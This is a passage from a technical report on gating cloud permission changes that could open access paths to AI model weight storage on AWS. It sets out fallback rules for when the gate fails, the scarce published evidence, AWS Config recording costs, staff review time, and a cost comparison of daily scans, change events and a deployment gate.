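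Blocking every permission change when the gate fails would be much harder to justify, because with 2,000 changes a day, a 1% failure rate would stop about 20 of them. A simple backup rule can sort the changes without the graph. It blocks any plan that changes an organisation-wide policy or touches an account on a list saved each night. The list contains the accounts that hold weights and the accounts whose principals can get into one. The rule lets other plans through and queues them for checking when the gate recovers. Plans that only delete permissions should also go through, so that a broken gate can't stop somebody from closing a path.

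An undetermined result differs from a crash because the gate is working and can report which policy it couldn't read or interpret. For weight storage, the gate should still block the plan, but it should send the message to someone who can resolve the question, for example by giving the collector permission to read the key's policy.

### What is known about gates like this

Very little. No organisation seems to have published how many dangerous changes a path-level gate stopped or how often it blocked a safe one.

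The closest public example is a conference talk, *Pipeline Precognition* (Geesaman, 2024), which presented two programs for Google Cloud. Caizen keeps a graph of the cloud nearly up to date and calculates attack paths. Psychiac runs in the deployment pipeline and uses that graph to work out which paths a proposed change would introduce, which is essentially the procedure described here. The talk's abstract reports no measurements.

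The commercial products are harder to judge:

| Product | What the vendor describes | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudrail | Combines a Terraform plan with a snapshot of the live cloud | "Three times fewer alerts", with no method |
| Wiz | Scans every Terraform plan and can block it | None |
| Overmind | Estimates which resources a Terraform change could affect | None |
| ThreatModeler | Generates threat models from a plan | None |

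Indeni (2021) announced Cloudrail and made the claim about alerts in a press release. Cloudrail's project page describes rules that run against a model of the environment and can stop a deployment. This is broader than matching text in one file, but it is not necessarily a search for paths. Wiz, a cloud security company, gives the example of a rule that buckets must block public access. This rule checks one resource, although Wiz also sells a graph of live environments. The descriptions of the other two products come from short listings in HashiCorp's partner directory, titled *Overmind* and *ThreatModeler Software, Inc*.

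Computer networks offer better evidence that comparing paths before and after a change is practical. *Relational Network Verification* (2024) describes Rela, a tool that simulates a network with and without a proposed change and compares the routes traffic would take. In a case study based on a real change, Rela found 15 violations showing that an early version of the change had failed to move the intended traffic. It also reported harmless side effects, and engineers had to refine their description of what should change. Rela then validated the correct version automatically, whereas engineers had originally inspected the differences by hand. A team introducing an access gate will probably also need to correct its approved-path list at first. Adoption may be slow too, since *Aether* (2026) reports that open-source tools for verifying networks remain little used in production despite a decade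 of growth.

Because so little is published, a team has to produce its own figures. It can save three months of plans, each with the graph as it was before the change, and run them through the gate before making the gate binding. In the example, that is about 900 relevant changes. If the gate wrongly fails 2% of them, it will block a legitimate deployment about once every five days. The team can then decide whether to accept that rate or improve the approved-path list first.

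Old plans probably include few dangerous pairs, so the team should test such pairs deliberately. It can use the decoy bucket and two test roles to submit harmless copies of Changes 1 and 2 as separate deployments from different repositories, in both orders and simultaneously. The gate should let exactly one change through in each test.

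## What the pipeline costs to run

In the example organisation, the pipeline's AWS services cost about $1,500 a month in total. Staff time costs several times as much, mostly for maintenance, reviewing alerts and waiting at the gate. The prices below are for AWS's US Regions, before tax, and assume a 30-day month.

### Continuous or daily recording

AWS Config charges for each configuration item, a record of one resource's settings. With continuous recording, Config creates an item whenever the resource changes, at $0.003 per item. With daily recording, each item costs $0.012. Config creates at most one daily item per resource, and only if the settings differ from those in the previous item, according to AWS's *RecordingMode*.

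Since one daily item costs as much as four continuous ones, daily recording is cheaper only for resources that change more than four times on the days they change. If a resource changes at random, μ times a day on average, the two modes cost

0.003μ and 0.012(1 − e^(−μ))

dollars a day. These are equal at about 3.9 changes a day, and weight buckets change far less often than that. If the 10 relevant daily changes are spread evenly over the 40 buckets, continuous recording of all 40 costs 90 cents a month and daily recording costs about $3.20. The team would pay more for older information.

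Daily recording saves money on a role that changes often. A role that changes 20 times a day costs $1.80 a month to record continuously and $0.36 to record daily. For that $1.44 saving, the team sees changes up to a day late and loses 19 of the 20 versions of the role's settings each day. Daily recording also misses 96% of one-hour grants and leaves the graph as a whole only 10% fresh.

AWS advises switching a resource type to daily recording only if it produces more than four items a day and the switch would cut that number by more than 75%. It compared the two modes in two test environments:

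| Environment | Continuous items per day | Daily items per day | Cost per day, continuous | Cost per day, daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short jobs, all resources | 2,954 | 440 | $8.86 | $5.28 |
| Machines that run for over a day, with their disks and networks | 7,859 | 4,401 | $23.58 | $52.81 |

Daily recording cut the cost by 40% for short jobs but more than doubled it for long-running machines. With daily recording, the machines themselves produced 90% fewer items, but their disks produced only 29% fewer. In the short-job environment, continuous recording produced two items a day for encryption keys, while daily recording produced none. Those two items could matter more than all the others for a graph of access to weights.

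Customers can choose continuous or daily recording for each resource type. A sensible choice is to record users, roles, groups, policies, buckets and keys continuously, and the network settings of short-lived training machines daily. AWS's *Recording Frequency* lists immediate detection of unauthorised changes as one benefit of continuous recording.

Config can also record whether each resource complies with the customer's rules. In the long-running environment, these results were 42,784 of the roughly 69,000 continuous items a day and cost $128 a day. The budget below excludes them because the pipeline does its own checks.

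### The monthly AWS bill

The budget covers change events, a nightly scan and a gate on every change, with these assumptions:

- The organisation makes 60,000 permission changes a month. Each produces two Config items, because a change to one resource can create items for related ones.
- The nightly scan makes 11,000 requests, and the worker makes three more for each change.
- The worker needs five seconds and 1 GB of memory per change. Each search of the graph needs three seconds and 2 GB.
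- Engineers resubmit a third of the changes, so the gate tests 80,000 a month, with three custom policy checks each.
- Programs read files in the weight buckets 50 million times a month.

| Item | Monthly use | Price | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording changes in Config | 120,000 items | $0.003 each | $360 |
| Event delivery | 60,000 events | $1.00 per million | $0.06 |
| API reads | 510,000 requests | Allowance | $5 |
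| Computation | 1.2 million GB-seconds | $0.0000167 each | $20 |
| Graph database | One server, 10 GB, 50 million reads and writes | $0.348 an hour, plus storage and use | $262 |
| Custom policy checks | 240,000 calls | $0.002 each | $480 |
| Internal access analysis | 40 buckets | $9 each | $360 |
| Logging file reads | 50 million events | $0.10 per 100,000 | $50 |
| Total | | | about $1,540 |

Event delivery is almost free, so cutting the number of events saves very little. According to AWS's *Amazon EventBridge*, the service accepts AWS's own management events at no charge and bills only for delivering them to another account.

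Most requests that read permissions are also free, but some services charge small fees per request, so the $5 is an estimated allowance. The requests can also increase the CloudTrail and GuardDuty bills. AWS delivers the first copy of CloudTrail's management events free and charges $2.00 per 100,000 events for each further copy. If every account already has its own trail, adding one for the whole organisation creates a second copy of every event. At 100 million events a month, that copy would cost $2,000, more than the rest of the pipeline, so the team should use an existing trail if it can. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, bills by the number of CloudTrail events it analyses, according to Vantage's *AmazonGuardDuty*, so a collector that makes many requests adds slightly to that bill.

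AWS charges for computation by the GB-second (one gigabyte of memory for one second), plus $0.20 per million requests. The first 400,000 GB-seconds a month are free, but the budget ignores this because other programs may use up the allowance. Even searching the whole graph again after every change costs only $6 a month, so programming a faster method would not pay for itself here.

The graph database is expensive for such a small graph. AWS's *Amazon Neptune* lists one modest server at $250.56 a month, whether or not anyone uses it. The example's 60,000 role-assumption edges would fit in half a megabyte, so a program could load them from a file for almost nothing. The $262 buys investigators a convenient way to search the graph. If the gate depends on the database, a standby server adds another $251.

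The custom policy checks are the largest cost. AWS charges for each call, at $0.0020 in the US according to *A Guide to Installing and Harnessing the Benefits of AWS IAM Access* by C1, which sells access-management software. Config rules can also test a resource before deployment, for $0.001 per evaluation. These pre-deployment tests are free if the same rule also checks deployed resources, but the team still pays for the checks on deployed resources.

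### Paying AWS to analyse access

AWS's internal access analysis costs $9 per resource per month. The newsletter Last Week in AWS reported that price when the feature launched in June 2025. The slide deck *Tokyo_reInforce_2025_recap_iam_access_analyzer* (h-ashisan, 2025) gives the same figure from AWS's pricing page. Both sources are over a year old, so the price is worth confirming before the team commits.

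The newsletter called the price far beyond reasonable and estimated that the feature would raise its own AWS bill from $504 to about $1,750, an increase equal to the charge for about 138 resources. Each resource costs $9 a month to analyse, whether it is a bucket of old web pages or a bucket of weights, so the analysis makes sense only for a short list of sensitive resources. Analysing the 40 weight buckets costs $360 a month, but if each of the 200 accounts had 20 buckets, analysing them all would cost $36,000 a month.

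AWS checks the buckets daily for that $360. The analysis covers buckets and some database resources, but AWS doesn't list encryption keys or disk snapshots as supported. AWS charges per analyser, so the company pays twice if two teams monitor the same bucket with separate analysers.

A separate analysis finds roles, credentials and permissions that nobody uses. AWS charges $0.20 per user or role per month, or $2,400 a month for all 12,000. Limiting the analysis to ten accounts with 60 users and roles each would cost $120 a month. The analysis could be good value for finding old access like the forgotten roles in the Qubole intrusions, but the budget excludes it because it doesn't help keep the graph current.

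### What alerts cost to review

No organisation seems to have published how much staff time such a pipeline takes, so the hours in the rest of this budget are assumptions. An engineer's time costs $100 an hour, including overheads.

Let *N* be the number of alerts a month and *f* the share that are false. If a false alert takes *m*₁ minutes to dismiss, a real one takes *m*₂ minutes to resolve, and an hour costs *w*, the monthly cost of review is

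*N* × [*f* *m*₁ + (1 − *f*) *m*₂] × *w* / 60

At $100 an hour, labour costs more than the $1,540 monthly AWS bill once staff spend over 15.4 hours a month on the pipeline. If an average alert takes half an hour, staff exceed that threshold at 31 alerts a month, or about one a day.

Suppose that one in 20 of the 10 relevant daily changes opens an unapproved path. That gives 15 real alerts a month. If dismissing a false alert takes 20 minutes and resolving a real one takes 90, the cost depends mainly on how many false alerts come with them:

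| Share of alerts that are false | Alerts per month | Staff hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 22.5 | $2,250 |
| 50% | 30 | 27.5 | $2,750 |
| 90% | 150 | 67.5 | $6,750 |
| 99% | 1,500 | 517.5 | $51,750 |

Reviewing a check's results can cost far more than running it. If AWS's test for new access covered every policy, the calls would cost a few hundred dollars. Reviewing its 1,000 failures a day at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours a month, the full-time work of about 16 engineers, and cost $250,000.

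When AWS's analyser can't determine whether a policy gives an outsider access, it reports that it does. AWS says this is meant to minimise missed access, but it also causes false alarms, and C1 lists the time wasted investigating them among the product's drawbacks. For 40 buckets of weights, a few extra reviews are worth doing to miss less, but treating everything in 200 accounts this way could keep a whole team busy.

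### Building, maintaining and waiting

A nightly scan is the simplest system to build, at an assumed two person-months. Adding change events raises the assumed build time to four person-months, and adding a gate as well raises it to eight. A person-month is 160 hours and costs $16,000, spread over three years in the budget. Maintenance takes 15 hours a month for the scan alone, 30 with change events, and 50 with the gate as well. Much of that time goes on new AWS features, changed permissions and collectors that stop working.

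A gate also delays developers. Suppose it adds one minute to each of the 60,000 monthly changes. That is 1,000 hours in total, but most deployments run while the engineer does something else. If someone actually sits waiting for one change in 20, the loss is 50 hours, or $5,000. Two smaller delays add to this:

- The gate wrongly blocks 2% of the 300 relevant changes. Each of these six blocks costs two hours, for a total of 12 hours.
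- Another 30 plans contain values that the gate can't determine, so an engineer has to split them. At 15 minutes each, that takes 7.5 hours.

Waiting therefore costs 69.5 hours a month, or $6,950, over four times the whole AWS bill.

The gate saves some time on alerts. If 10 of the 15 unapproved paths would have come from deployments, engineers can correct those plans in half an hour each instead of cleaning up after deployment. The five paths from direct edits still take 90 minutes each, and false alerts fall from 15 to five.

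### Three designs compared

The table combines these costs for three designs. The daily-scan design doesn't use Config, change events or custom policy checks. The design with a gate also includes the change events and the daily scan.

| Monthly cost | Daily scan | Events and daily scan | Events, daily scan and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS services | $680 | $1,050 | $1,540 |
| Building, spread over three years | $890 | $1,780 | $3,560 |
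| Maintenance | $1,500 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Alerts and corrected plans | $2,750 | $2,750 | $1,420 |
| Developers' delays | $0 | $0 | $6,950 |
| Total | $5,820 | $8,580 | $18,470 |
| Delay before a new path appears | Up to a day | Usually minutes | None if the gate blocks it, usually minutes for direct edits |

Adding events to the daily scan costs $2,760 a month and reduces how long unapproved paths stay open. Suppose staff close each path an hour after the graph shows it. With daily scans alone, a path stays open for 13 hours on average, or 195 hours a month across all 15 paths. With events that arrive within five minutes, the total falls to about 16 hours, so each hour of exposure avoided costs about $15.

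The gate costs another $9,890 a month and cuts the number of paths that open each month to five, from 15 with events alone. Against an intruder who is already inside and needs eight minutes, that number is more useful than hours of exposure, because the intruder can use a path that stays open for one hour as easily as one that stays open for 13. The gate looks like poor value when measured by hours, since it prevents only about 11 more hours of exposure a month, at over $900 an hour. However, hours are a good measure only if an intruder is equally likely to arrive at any time.

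### What changes the ranking

The next table shows the monthly totals under different assumptions. In the row with 90% false alerts, the gate's wrong blocks rise in the same proportion, from six a month to 54, because the alerts and the gate use the same graph.

| Changed assumption | Daily scan | Events and daily scan | Events, daily scan and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,800 | $8,600 | $18,500 |
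| All AWS prices double | $6,500 | $9,600 | $20,000 |
| 90% of alerts are false | $9,800 | $12,600 | $29,400 |
| The gate adds five minutes per change | $5,800 | $8,600 | $38,500 |
| The gate tests only 5% of changes | $5,800 | $8,600 | $13,300 |
| A real alert takes eight hours to resolve | $15,600 | $18,300 | $21,700 |
| The gate tests only 5% of changes and a real alert takes eight hours | $15,600 | $18,300 | $16,500 |

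Doubling every AWS price changes the running cost little. The gate's speed matters far more, since four extra minutes per change cost $20,000 a month. A wrong block at the gate also takes two hours of somebody's time, compared with 20 minutes for a false alert.

The most useful way to cut costs is to send fewer changes through the gate. The 5% in the table, or 100 changes a day, represents changes to organisation-wide policies and to accounts that hold weights or lead to them. At that rate, the gate costs less than relying on events alone if resolving a real alert takes a full eight-hour day. That is quite plausible for an asset this valuable, since someone may have to check whether anybody copied the weights.

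Daily scans are the cheapest design in every row, but the totals leave out the cost of a theft. Suppose losing the weights would cost the developer $100 million. Testing every change costs $989 for each path the gate blocks, so it pays for itself if more than about one in 100,000 of those paths would have led to a theft. If the gate tests only 5% of changes and blocks the same 10 paths, the threshold falls to about one in 210,000. Nobody knows the true probability, but it would take a lot of confidence to put it below either figure. The example team should therefore use events and a nightly scan throughout the organisation, and gate only the changes that could affect the weights.

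A smaller company might reasonably choose differently. If it had five accounts and two buckets of weights, its building and maintenance costs would be almost the same, but it would have far fewer changes to process. AWS's own analysis would cost it $18 a month, and one person could check by hand each week for the chains of roles that the analysis doesn't follow.
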